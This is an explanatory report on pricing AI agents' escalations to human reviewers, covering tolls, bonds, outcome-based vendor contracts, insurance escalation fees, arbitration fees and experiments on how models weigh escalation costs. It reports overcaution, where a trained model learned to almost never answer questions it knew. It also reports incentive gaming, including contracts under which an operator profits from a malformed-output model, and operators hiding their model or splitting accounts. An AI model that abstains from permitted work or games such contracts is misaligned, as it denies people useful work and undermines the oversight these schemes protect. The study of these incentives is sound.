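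Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol agents do purchasing tasks in which each had to find the cheapest supplier that could meet an unstated deadline. When searches were expensive and the human was available only a quarter of the time, using the prices reduced costs by an average of 11.2%, though the reduction varied widely among the ten groups of tasks (standard deviation 27.2 percentage points). When searches were expensive but the human was always available, using the prices saved nothing.

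The agents chose the right supplier every time, so the experiment tested scheduling, not judgment. The model also assumes that the human's answers are correct and that agents never act on a guess. Prices based on bad estimates can make performance worse. When the scheduler underestimated the human's availability by 20 percentage points, it did slightly worse than the version without prices.

Economists call this kind of price a shadow price. It measures the loss that using a scarce resource imposes on everyone else. Because nobody pays it, an agent with a small budget is no worse off than one with a large budget. But the scheduler has to know how urgent each task is and be able to tell each agent what to do. Agents of competing operators have a reason to say that every task is urgent, and the scheduler can't make them search their own records first. A charge that operators have to pay gives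 them a reason not to exaggerate, but it again puts agents with small budgets at a disadvantage.

### Who should keep the money?

A platform that keeps the toll revenue may set the toll too high. In the example of the six-minute review, a $12 toll produces the largest total benefit, $109 an hour, but a $16 toll raises the most revenue. At $16, about 26% of agents leave without a review, and the total benefit falls to $101 an hour, of which the platform collects $94.

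A different form of charge can sometimes solve this. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) find in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* that the most profitable toll is also the best one for society if everyone values waiting time equally and the owner can use a two-part tariff, such as a membership fee plus a charge per request. The owner can then profit from the membership fee instead of inflating the toll. When people value their time differently, the most profitable toll can be too high, too low or right.

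The problem is worse when the person who decides whether a sender loses its deposit also receives the money. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed such a deposit as a remedy for unwanted email. They called it an attention bond:

1. The recipient announces how large a bond a stranger must post to send a message.
2. The sender posts the bond, and the message arrives.
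3. The recipient reads it and decides whether to return the bond or keep it.

Like other bonds, this one gives senders a reason to hold back messages the recipient won't want. Loder and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which charging for email made people send fewer messages and choose them more carefully, although recipients didn't treat a paid message as more valuable.

But recipients can also exploit the bond. Suppose the value of a message to its sender is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. Reading it costs the recipient $2 and, on average, gives them nothing of value. According to the formulas in the paper, the best bond for society is $2, which covers the cost of reading and lets 90% of messages through. A recipient who always keeps the bond would earn the most by setting it at $11, which lets only 45% through.

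A reviewer that could keep the bonds on claims it rejects would have a reason to reject valid ones. Suppose an agent posts a $50 bond on a claim that has a 90% chance of being valid. If the reviewer is accurate and honest, the agent loses $5 on average. If the reviewer also rejects half of the valid claims to keep the money, the average loss rises to $27.50, and the agent may also lose whatever it was claiming. In the extreme case, the reviewer keeps every bond, and the bond becomes a flat fee.

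Loder and colleagues suggest that a recipient might return the money anyway to show that they want to continue the conversation, to build a good reputation, or to attract senders who could write to someone else. These reasons are much weaker for a platform's reviewer, because an agent usually can't take its dispute elsewhere. Loder and colleagues also suggest giving forfeited bonds to a charity, the government or other users, so that the recipient gains nothing by misjudging a message.

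The last suggestion is the safest for agents. Reviewers should earn the same whether they uphold or reject a claim. If a dispute has two sides, the winner can receive the loser's bond, as in automated systems where one agent challenges another's claim. Otherwise, the bond could go to an independent fund that pays for random checks of unchallenged decisions. Paying it to the platform would preserve some of the bias, because the platform chooses the reviewers and writes the rules they apply.

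Bonds would be open to fraud even with a fair reviewer. Internet and e-mail policy and practice's *Attention Bonds* (2008) warned that criminals would trick people into writing to them and then keep the bonds. A platform that profits from rejected claims could similarly write vague rules to invite mistaken challenges. The article added that a $2 bond might be a large part of a week's spare income for someone using an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who might not have a bank account. Lim's *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) warned that hijacked computers could send messages at their owners' expense. An attacker who took over an agent could spend its operator's money in the same way, so operators would need spending limits and a quick way to cancel requests.

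*Internet and e-mail policy and practice* argued that bonds also need a reliable way to identify senders, and that once such a system exists, a reputation score deals with spam more directly. This objection is fair for agents that make many requests. A new operator has no reputation, but a bond lets it show that it takes its claim seriously.

### More capacity, automated checks and limits on workload

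A high congestion charge may be a sign that the platform needs more reviewers. If nine requests arrive an hour and the platform increases its capacity from ten reviews an hour to twelve, the average time to a ruling falls from an hour to 20 minutes. This saves agents a combined six hours of waiting for every hour of operation, worth $30 at $5 an hour. The cost of one more request to others also falls, from $45 to $5. If the extra capacity costs less than $30 an hour, the platform should add it before using fees to deter requests.

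Adding review capacity takes time, and it helps less if cheaper reviews attract more requests. Charging for requests can reduce the load immediately. But if the platform keeps the money, it earns income from a permanently overloaded reviewer and has less reason to hire another.

Automated first review could increase capacity more cheaply, as long as it reduces total human work. Suppose twelve requests arrive an hour and each takes a human six minutes, which makes 72 minutes of work every hour. If AI help reduces the human's time to four minutes per request, including the time to correct mistakes later, the platform must use it for more than half of the requests to bring the workload below 60 minutes. But if checking the AI's answer takes three minutes and one answer in five contains a mistake that later takes 20 minutes to fix, the average rises to seven minutes per request and automated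 review makes the overload worse.

Variation in review time matters too, because a few very long cases can delay all the others. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, AI cut the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some mistakes needed long corrections. As a result, AI made waits longer when the workload was below about 76% of what the team could handle without it. A platform should therefore record all the human time each request takes, including later corrections, before concluding that an automated reviewer saves time.

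A platform can guarantee that reviewers have enough time to read carefully by enforcing a limit on their workload, whereas prices and automation don't guarantee this. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of reviews one person may do in a given period, with separate caps for different levels of risk. When the load exceeds the cap, the platform must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An automated policy can decide on low-risk actions that are easy to undo, while people decide on those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to do serious harm.

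To find the right limit, the platform can slip requests with known errors into the queue and see how many the reviewers catch at different workloads. The measured error rates would replace the fatigue curve that *Oversight Has a Capacity* assumes. Reid and colleagues also suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each request, how often they overrule an agent and how old the oldest request is. The limit should be below the workload at which errors start to rise, as Naito proposes for patent offices and similar institutions.

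A workload limit protects the quality of each review, but the platform still has to choose which requests get one, whether by price, urgency, lottery or some mixture, and what happens to the rest. The $428 in escrow can stay there until a reviewer is free, though the delay does some harm to the buyer and seller. An agent asking to delete a database should also wait. But if it is asking to shut down a failing server before the damage spreads, waiting could be more dangerous than acting, so the operator needs to settle in advance what the agent may do when no reviewer is available.

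## Who bears the charge when an agent escalates?

An AI agent usually owns nothing, so losing $10 doesn't matter to it unless its training or instructions make it matter. Otherwise, a fee changes the agent's behavior through whoever pays it, because a company that loses money on its agent's requests can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch to another model. The payer may be the operator, but some contracts charge the vendor that supplies the agent, and some dispute systems charge the side whose decision someone has challenged.

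### Vendors that earn nothing from a hand-off

Some companies already pay for AI customer-service agents by result. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing, found such contracts only in customer service. Under Intercom's *Fin pricing*, a business pays $0.99 for each conversation that its Fin agent resolves and nothing if the customer asks for a person. Intercom therefore loses $0.99 whenever Fin escalates a conversation it could have resolved, so the pricing acts as a tax on escalation.

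Zendesk, a competitor, introduced a similar scheme in May 2026. The two companies treat silent customers and planned hand-offs differently.

| How the conversation ends | Does Intercom charge? | Does Zendesk charge? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets an answer and says nothing more | Yes, after 24 hours | Only if a language model judges, after 72 hours, that the answer solved the problem |
| The customer asks for a person | No | No |
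| The agent notices frustration and hands over | No | No |
| The agent finishes a procedure that the business designed to end with a person | Yes | No |

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes a charge that applies only when the customer confirms that the answer worked. Under its current terms, Intercom also charges for a resolution when a frustrated customer leaves without replying, although it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. On phone calls, Intercom charges even if the line drops after one answer.

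Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of solving a customer's problem, and half of the customers who get a bad answer give up without asking for a person. On average, Intercom earns $0.69 if Fin answers and nothing if Fin hands over immediately. About $0.30 of that comes from customers who left with their problem unsolved. Under Zendesk's terms, the vendor would earn nothing from those customers if the check were accurate, but answering would still earn more than handing over. The check uses a model that reads only the conversation, so it can't confirm whether a promised refund arrived.

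The business that uses the agent has a different incentive. If an employee costs it $5 per conversation, a hand-off saves it Intercom's $0.99 fee but costs it $5. The fee makes escalation slightly cheaper for the business but unprofitable for Intercom, so the effect on customers depends on who decides when the agent hands over. Businesses can write their own escalation rules, but Intercom designs Fin's default behaviour. A business that never changes the defaults leaves the decision to Intercom, which loses $0.99 when Fin hands over.

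In March 2026, Intercom began charging for planned hand-offs too. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that some businesses want a person to confirm a billing change or a disputed transaction after Fin has gathered the facts. Under the old contract, Intercom earned nothing for that work. Under the new one, the business pays the same $0.99 whether Fin finishes alone or hands over as planned, so Intercom no longer loses revenue on these hand-offs. Hand-offs under a business's general escalation rules remain free, which gives the business a reason to put its instructions in those rules.

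There is little direct evidence of how these contracts affect hand-offs. Intercom reports that Fin resolves 67% of conversations on average and that the rate has risen every month. Intercom's head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, said in the Stripe interview that the whole company was now focused on raising resolution rates. A rising rate could mean that Fin gives better answers, that it hands over less readily, or that more customers give up. To distinguish between these, a business could ask a random sample of the customers who left without saying whether their problem was solved.

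*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the online retailer Alibaba that compared chats begun by an AI agent with chats handled entirely by people. When the agent passed on a question it couldn't handle, customers' ratings and rates of repeat contact were about the same as in the all-human chats, though the chats took longer. When the hand-off came after software had detected that the customer was frustrated, people were much less able to rescue the chat. Frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, so the delay might not explain the whole difference. Still, a contract that pays the vendor to keep trying until the customer complains encourages the kind of hand-off that had the worst results.

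Vendors can also be paid per unit of text or by fixed subscription, and neither method makes a vendor lose a sale when its agent escalates. But *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that charging per unit of text can reward long-winded agents, and that a fixed subscription can reward a vendor for cutting costs with lower-quality work.

### Operators that pay when an agent's output fails

A charge on the operator is more direct, since the operator chooses the model and writes its instructions. In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen (2026) designs an insurance contract in which software checks each action before an agent can carry it out. The software compares the action's possible harm with that of a safe alternative, such as drafting a large refund for a person to approve. It sets aside money for the difference, called the toll. If the operator's budget can't cover the toll, the software uses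 the safe alternative or escalates.

Sometimes an agent's output is too malformed for the software to tell what the agent is trying to do. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes sending these malformed actions to a human and charging the operator an escalation fee. If the contract instead counted them as safe, the operator would avoid the toll and might prefer a model that fails often.

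Let *f* be the share of actions that are malformed, *V* the value to the operator of a successful action and *T* the average toll. Let *D* be what a failed action costs the operator in delay and lost work, and *E* the escalation fee. The operator's average gain per action is

(1 − *f*)(*V* − *T*) − *f*(*D* + *E*).

If one more action in every hundred fails, the operator loses *V* − *T* on that action and pays *D* + *E* instead. The failure benefits the operator if the toll it avoids is greater than *V* + *D* + *E*. To remove that benefit, the fee must satisfy

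*E* ≥ *T* − *V* − *D*.

If the insurer doesn't know *V* or *D*, which are private to the operator, it can set the fee equal to the average toll. This fee is high enough as long as *V* + *D* isn't negative.

Chen applied this to tests of four models. Kimi-K2.5 produced malformed actions in all six pilot runs, and 35.6% of its actions were malformed in a further 25 runs. The rate was zero for the other three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1. The average toll was about $7,131. Chen assumed that a successful action was worth $1,350 and that a failed one cost the operator $500, which gives a minimum fee of about $5,282.

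| Share of malformed actions | Operator's average result with no fee | With a $5,282 fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the three reliable models) | −$5,782 | −$5,782 |
| 35.6% (Kimi, larger test) | −$3,901 | −$5,782 |
| 100% (Kimi, pilot) | −$500 | −$5,782 |

Without the fee, the operator does best with the model that never works. The fee removes that advantage, but the operator then loses $5,782 per action whichever model it uses, and would do better not to deploy an agent. The loss is so large because the toll is a cautious estimate, about five times the average loss from a destructive action in the tests. When Chen tried 48 combinations of *V* and *D*, failing was profitable in 45 of them, which may be due as much to the size of the toll as to operators' behaviour. There is no evidence in the tests that anyone chose Kimi because it failed.

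A fee for malformed output is reasonable in principle. The agent hasn't decided that it needs help, and someone has to work out what it meant. The operator can also make malformed output less common by fixing the software or using a more reliable model.

Chen's contract mostly treats a sincere request for help differently. When an action would commit the operator to an outside party, the safe alternative is to escalate to a human, and safe alternatives carry no toll. An agent that asks for a person in the correct format should therefore pay nothing. But an agent that explains its doubts in ordinary prose, when the software expects a structured command, would look like one whose output had failed.

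The rule for ambiguous output could also apply to an honest agent. In one of Chen's examples, the software can't tell whether an agent's output is a request to refund $400 or to email an invoice. The refund would require a reserve of $200 and the email $400, so the software sets aside the larger amount, and the operator also pays the escalation fee. If the agent was unsure which action was right and was trying to ask someone to choose, the operator pays more because the agent showed its uncertainty. To avoid this, operators would need to give agents a standard command for asking a question, and the contract would need to exempt that command from the fee.

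Applying the fee to every escalation would be a serious mistake. Chen's formula sets the fee so that failing is no better for the operator than acting. If asking for help cost the operator as much as failing, it would be no better than acting either, and the operator would have no financial reason to let an unsure agent ask. The fee also depends on the toll that the agent avoids, not on the reviewer's time, so it would be highest for the most dangerous actions, where a question is most useful.

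### Companies that pay for each claim against them

American consumer contracts often require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually instead of joining a class action. Lawyers have responded with mass arbitration, in which they file many similar claims together and the company owes fees for each claim.

The American Arbitration Association's *Consumer Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* (2026) applies when lawyers coordinate at least 25 similar claims. To start, the claimants together pay $3,125 and the company pays $8,125. These fees cover an arbitrator's decisions on preliminary questions, such as whether the claimants met the filing requirements. If the cases continue, both sides pay for each one, and their initial payments count towards the total.

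| Fee per case | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 cases | $325 | $125 |
| Cases 501 to 1,500 | $250 | $75 |
| Cases 1,501 to 3,000 | $175 | $75 |
| Further cases | $100 | $75 |
| Appointing an arbitrator directly | $450 | $50 |

The company also pays $600 when the association schedules a hearing, and $300 for each hour of the arbitrator's time. The law firm Goodwin (2024) calculated that 10,000 claims would cost a company $5.875 million, or about $588 per claim, before it could contest their merits. That is 62% less than under the earlier rules. The claimants would pay an average of $127.50 each under the same schedule.

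Suppose each claim is for $100 and the company expects to lose 5% of them, for a total of $50,000 in awards. It would still save money by paying every claimant up to about $590 to avoid the fees. A claimant who expected a ruling wouldn't pay $127.50 to pursue $100, even with a perfect case, so the claims are worth filing only because the company has a reason to settle. One-way fee-shifting creates the same nuisance problem, but here the company owes most of the fees even if it wins. An arbitrator can shift the costs to a claimant only if the claim is patently frivolous, its purpose is harassment, or the law requires it.

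*Private Power Public Harm* (2025), from the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group, argues that lawyers use the fees as leverage and that the claims are often frivolous. By contrast, *Recent Developments in Mandatory Arbitration Warfare* (2023) argues that arbitration clauses and bans on class actions had eliminated many legal claims and saved companies billions of dollars, until mass arbitration put the companies on the defensive. The arithmetic fits both views. If 90% of the $100 claims were valid, the same fees would force the company to deal with $900,000 of liability that no customer would have pursued alone.

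There are too few rulings to settle this disagreement. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* reports that consumers submitted 104,556 claims in 81 mass arbitrations in 2025, and only 3,665 cases, including some from earlier years, went to the stage where arbitrators consider the merits. Of the 6,360 cases that closed at that stage, 72% settled, about 21% were withdrawn and fewer than 1% ended in an award. In 96% of the settled cases, the parties agreed before an arbitrator was appointed, which would have cost the company another $450. The association suggests that the parties may have wanted to avoid that cost, and that preliminary rulings or early decisions in similar cases may also have helped them agree.

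Charging the respondent for every claim would be risky for a platform whose users have AI agents, because an agent can write 10,000 claims in minutes. The platform could instead charge a single fee to decide the question the claims share, then apply the answer to all of them. It could also make the respondent pay only for the claims it loses. In disputes between businesses, the arbitration association puts more of the initial risk on claimants. Its *Mass Arbitration and Mediation Fee Schedule* for cases outside consumer and employment law charges the filing side a flat $20,000 to begin.

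### Platforms that pay for outside review

Article 21 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets people challenge a social media platform's decision to remove a post, leave one up or suspend an account. They can take the dispute to any certified independent body, whose decision isn't binding. *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*, a guide from the Czech telecoms regulator (CTU), says the user pays nothing or a nominal fee. The body may charge the platform a reasonable fee, up to the cost of the procedure. If the user wins, the platform reimburses their fees and reasonable costs. A user who loses normally doesn't have to cover the platform's costs.

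ADR Center, a certified body, charges users nothing for review and bills the platform for the full cost, according to its *Service Fees*. Its simplest category covers cases about one user and one piece of content that take no more than two hours of professional work. An AI agent could therefore file such a dispute for free and make the platform pay for up to two hours of a person's time.

So far, free access hasn't led mainly to hopeless cases, at least among the disputes that reviewers could examine. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026 about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, of which over half were eligible. The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content. A filing fee would have prevented many of these successful challenges,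 because a post has no cash value to most people and they would probably not pay even $10 to have it restored.

Early figures looked even worse for the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) counted over 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025, more than three-quarters of them against the platform. But the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute* notes that this share includes cases where the platform supplied no content to review. According to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, YouTube had supplied none, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes about it. The 59% figure is more useful because it leaves out such cases, though it still measures how often one body disagreed with the platforms, not how often they were wrong.

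The number of disputes may become a problem. The centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, and also had to sort through thousands that fell outside its remit or lacked information. Across Europe, DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* found that five dispute bodies had reported tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions. Because users choose the body and platforms pay, a body could attract more business by ruling for users. A fixed budget from a shared fund would remove that incentive, but it would also limit how many cases the body could take.

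The European rules give companies less reason to settle weak claims than American mass arbitration does, because the fee can't exceed the cost of the procedure and a platform that loses can ignore the decision. These two features also weaken the protection for users, since a platform may find it cheaper to pay for reviews and ignore them than to make better decisions. An agent platform that controls the money in escrow could easily make rulings binding, so a charge for lost cases could have more effect on the respondent's behaviour.

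### Operators with no money or many identities

A charge can't deter an operator that will never pay it. Chen gives an example in which an operator secretly uses a less reliable model than the one it declared. The contract charges a toll of 50% on $1,000 of refunds for the declared model and 70% for the one actually in use, so the lie saves $200. If the insurer has a 30% chance of detecting it, the penalty must be at least

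$200 ÷ 0.3 ≈ $667.

Now suppose the operator has only $300 when the insurer catches it. The expected penalty falls to $90, and the lie earns the operator $110 on average. Raising the penalty to $10,000 would make no difference, because the operator couldn't pay it. Better detection would help, because at a 70% detection rate the $300 would be enough to deter the lie. Otherwise, the insurer has to collect a deposit, with the usual cost to honest operators that are short of cash.

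An operator with plenty of money can get a similar result by splitting its activity across several accounts. In another of Chen's examples, each account pays nothing on its first $100 of refunds and 50% on the rest. One account with $1,000 of refunds pays $450, but an operator that splits those refunds evenly across ten accounts pays nothing.

Chen's solution is to add up everything under common control before calculating the toll. If *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the amounts that pass through the separate accounts, the operator pays

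toll on (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub> + …),

instead of a separate toll on each amount. In the example, the combined toll is 50% of the whole $1,000, or $500, however the operator divides it. Chen proves that no division among sessions, related companies or proxy agents can reduce this amount.

The proof assumes that the contract can identify all of an operator's accounts. If five of the ten accounts appear to belong to strangers, the operator pays only $250. Chen requires that an operator can't escape the total by relabelling actions or using proxies, but checking this takes company records, payment details or audits. The American Arbitration Association has an easier task when it groups claims into a mass arbitration, because the claims are against the same company and the same lawyers often sign them. Agents' accounts may have no such visible link. A platform that relied on similar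 behaviour instead could wrongly treat two unrelated shops as one operator because they rent the same vendor's agent.

Whether a platform needs to verify operators' identities depends on how it charges. If every request costs $10, an operator gains nothing by splitting its requests across several accounts, since ten requests cost $100 either way. It does gain if the first few requests are free or the price rises with each operator's use. A platform that wants to protect small operators with a free allowance therefore has to verify identity, or the largest operators will collect the allowance many times over.

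### Paying only for work that passes inspection

Another approach is to pay the vendor or operator according to the results of occasional inspections. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) studies contracts in which the client first sees a cheap sign of quality and can then pay for a second opinion. With AI-written code, for example, the client can check whether it compiles for almost nothing, then pay a skilled programmer to inspect it. The contract sets which results to inspect and how much the vendor earns for each outcome. Payments never fall below zero, so the vendor needs no deposit, but it loses income if an inspector finds poor work.

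Inspection can cost as much as the net gain from good work. In one of their examples, good work costs the vendor $1 and is worth $2 to the client, while careless work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The client can't tell the two apart from the cheap sign, and an inspection costs $1. To get good work, the client has to spend $1 on inspection and pay the vendor $1, which adds up to the full $2 the work is worth.

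Random inspection reduces the cost. The client could inspect one job in ten, pay $10 for each inspected job that is good, and pay nothing for the rest. The vendor still earns $1 per job on average, while the client spends 10 cents per job on inspection and keeps 90 cents. Inspecting one job in 100 and paying $100 would be even cheaper. Garbuz and colleagues prove that there may be no best contract with random inspection, because the client can always promise a larger payment with a smaller chance. A vendor may also doubt that the client will carry out an inspection that could trigger a $100 payment.

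One proposed remedy is a rule that an inspected job can never earn more than an uninspected one. A best contract then exists, but in this example it again leaves the client with nothing. To make careless work unprofitable while inspecting one job in ten, the client would have to pay $10 for every job that passes inspection or isn't inspected. These contracts are therefore most useful when inspection is cheap compared with the value of the work, or when the cheap sign helps the client decide what to inspect.

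For a customer-service agent, the client could inspect a random sample of both closed conversations and hand-offs. It could pay the vendor the same amount for a good answer as for a hand-off the inspector considers necessary, and nothing for an answer that left the customer stuck. The vendor would then no longer lose $0.99 because its agent asked for help. But an operator can lose only its pay, so a contract like this is a weak deterrent when misconduct is worth more than the job. For example, losing a $1 payment won't deter a seller that can gain $428 from a false delivery claim.

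## Do AI agents respond to a price on escalation as intended?

If a review costs *r* and an error costs *w*, an agent should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − *r*/*w*, so a higher review price lowers the cut-off. If an error costs $40, the cut-off is 75% for a $10 review and 50% for a $20 review.

But the agent can compare the cut-off only with its own estimate of its chance of being right. Suppose that estimate is always 15 percentage points too high. At a review price of $10, the agent acts alone whenever its true chance is above 60%. If its true chance is 65%, it accepts an expected loss of $14 to avoid a $10 review. At a price of $20, it acts alone whenever its true chance is above 35%. If its true chance is 40%, it accepts an expected loss of $24 to avoid a $20 review.

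A price that suits a well-calibrated agent, whose estimates match how often it is right, is therefore too high for an overconfident one. A platform that knew the agent overestimated by 15 points could charge $4 instead of $10. The agent would then ask whenever its estimate was below 90%, which corresponds to a 75% chance of being right. This works only if the agent is equally overconfident about every task.

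### How models weigh a stated cost

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on five kinds of decision, using records of what people had decided or done. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom people would want a self-driving car to save in a crash. The paper reports the crash dilemmas separately, because agents don't normally face them.

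Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, and then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. By comparing cases with different hints, the researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

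The thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points above that of the larger GPT-5-mini. If the right threshold is 75%, GPT-5-mini escalates too rarely and Llama 3.3 too often, so a fee that improved Llama 3.3's decisions would make GPT-5-mini's worse.

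The researchers then removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. This estimate was too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on one group of loans to 27 points too high on one group of comments. These results suggest that a uniform discount wouldn't correct for overconfidence, though the measure is indirect, since a missing hint might change how often a model escalates for other reasons.

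Next, the researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% sure that its action is right. They also tried giving the models more room to reason.

| What the model had | Qwen3.5-9B: decisions that followed the rule | GPT-5-mini: decisions that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
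| Hint and stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, stated cost and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The runs with extra reasoning used samples of 50 cases instead of 250. Extra reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it followed the rule no more often. To follow the rule more often, Qwen needed both the price and extra reasoning to work out what the price implied.

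The prompt only described a cost to these models, and their choices didn't affect their budgets or later training. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can apply a price stated in its prompt, and gives little evidence about whether paying one would change its behaviour.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then followed the rule in at least 98% of cases on every dataset, including the film choices, which were left out of training. Without the hint, that share fell to about 84% on the two datasets they checked. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it had not learned to judge its own accuracy and made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost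 ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it followed the rule only 48–68% of the time.

### Asking when help can only lose points

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models lost points whenever they consulted an expert. Seven open-weight models each saw 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and charge for waiting. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. The best policy was therefore to consult the expert when the model's confidence was below the expert's accuracy minus the total charge. The researchers measured confidence separately and adjusted it to match how often each model was right.

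At the highest penalty for waiting, 1.5 points, a model that consulted the expert scored at most −0.5 even if the expert was correct, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored zero. All seven models still consulted the expert, at rates from 21% to 94%.

Introducing a small charge often increased requests for help. Raising the waiting cost from zero to 0.1 points should have cut requests by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models they rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. The models also responded little to the quality of the help. When help was free and the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, requests should have increased by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the changes ranged from −4 to +6.

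All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, so they weren't asking at random. But in five of them, a higher waiting cost increased asking at every level of confidence, so the charge didn't remove either needed or needless requests.

Part of the explanation may be that mentioning a charge draws attention to the option of asking. When the researchers deducted nothing and added only that the expert would reply after zero seconds, asking rose in five models, by as much as 23 points. The models also had trouble using the charge to decide whether to ask. They could nearly always pick the larger of two numbers, but when they had to work out the better action from an accuracy and a charge, they chose correctly only 59–69% of the time. Giving them the expected score for each action raised this to 83–100%. But in a separate test on science questions, a table of scores also made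 the models' own answers less accurate, by 6 to 36 points under the original settings.

The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode and read each choice from the first character of the reply, so the models could not work anything out before answering. Qwen3.5-9B also made little use of a stated cost until it was allowed to reason, which suggests that some of these failures would be smaller in an agent that reasons before deciding whether to escalate.

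### Applying the price outside the model

Software can apply the rule if the model supplies only an estimate of its chances. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that can hand a problem to a stronger one partway through its answer. The stronger model can also be wrong. If it is right with probability *q*, the cut-off at the end of the answer becomes

*q* − *r*/*w*.

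With a $10 review, a $40 mistake and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the cut-off is 65% instead of 75%.

The software should usually be slower to escalate early in an answer, because each further step gives more evidence about whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation of 40-step answers, the best cut-off for escalating stayed between 2% and 8% until the last step, when it jumped to 75%. This policy escalated 40% of problems and got 96% right, while a simpler policy that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% and got 93% right.

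Shaikh then made some failing answers look like successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, because the software no longer detected some of the problems it should have escalated. Changing the price of escalation can't fix this, because the price affects confidently wrong and confidently right answers in the same way.

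Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 programming tasks, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The small model solved 62% and the large one 81%. Of the 97 tasks that the small model failed, the large one could solve only 54, so escalating the other 43 would not have helped. With a fixed cut-off of 50%, the software escalated 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through the small model's answer, and the pair solved 75%. Waiting for each answer to finish before deciding would have taken about 40% more text for the same accuracy. This comparison counts text from both models equally, although the larger model's text costs more.

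The estimate of success became more accurate as the small model wrote. When one answer would succeed and another would fail, the estimate was higher for the successful one 51% of the time at the start, barely better than chance, and 76% at the end. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern in database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in its instructions when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A pricing scheme that makes agents buy their questions before starting work would force them to choose those questions when they know least about the task.

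Shaikh predicted that the method's advantage would shrink as the estimates became less reliable, but didn't test this on real models. The test also used a fixed cut-off rather than the changing one from the simulation.

You et al. also tested outside software that decided when to escalate, using eight models that could each request an answer from a larger one. Software that compared a model's confidence with the charge earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. But software that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well. At any given price, that version has a model escalate either every question or none, so the gain came from responding to the price rather than from identifying the hard questions.

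### What a penalty teaches

A penalty in training changes the agent itself, and the change can be larger than intended. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied models that could decline to answer. A correct answer earned a point, a wrong one lost points and declining scored zero. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model almost stopped answering, although a rational model would decline only when it was likely to be wrong. It rarely answered even questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

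The training set contained many questions that the model was likely to get wrong. Penalties on those questions made it less likely to answer any question, including those it knew. Once it almost never answered, it had almost no rewarded answers left to learn from. The average score rose towards zero throughout, so the model seemed to be improving. When the researchers removed the rewards and penalties for the hard questions, the model kept answering the questions it knew. A larger model also almost stopped answering, and began to recover only after more than 6,000 training steps.

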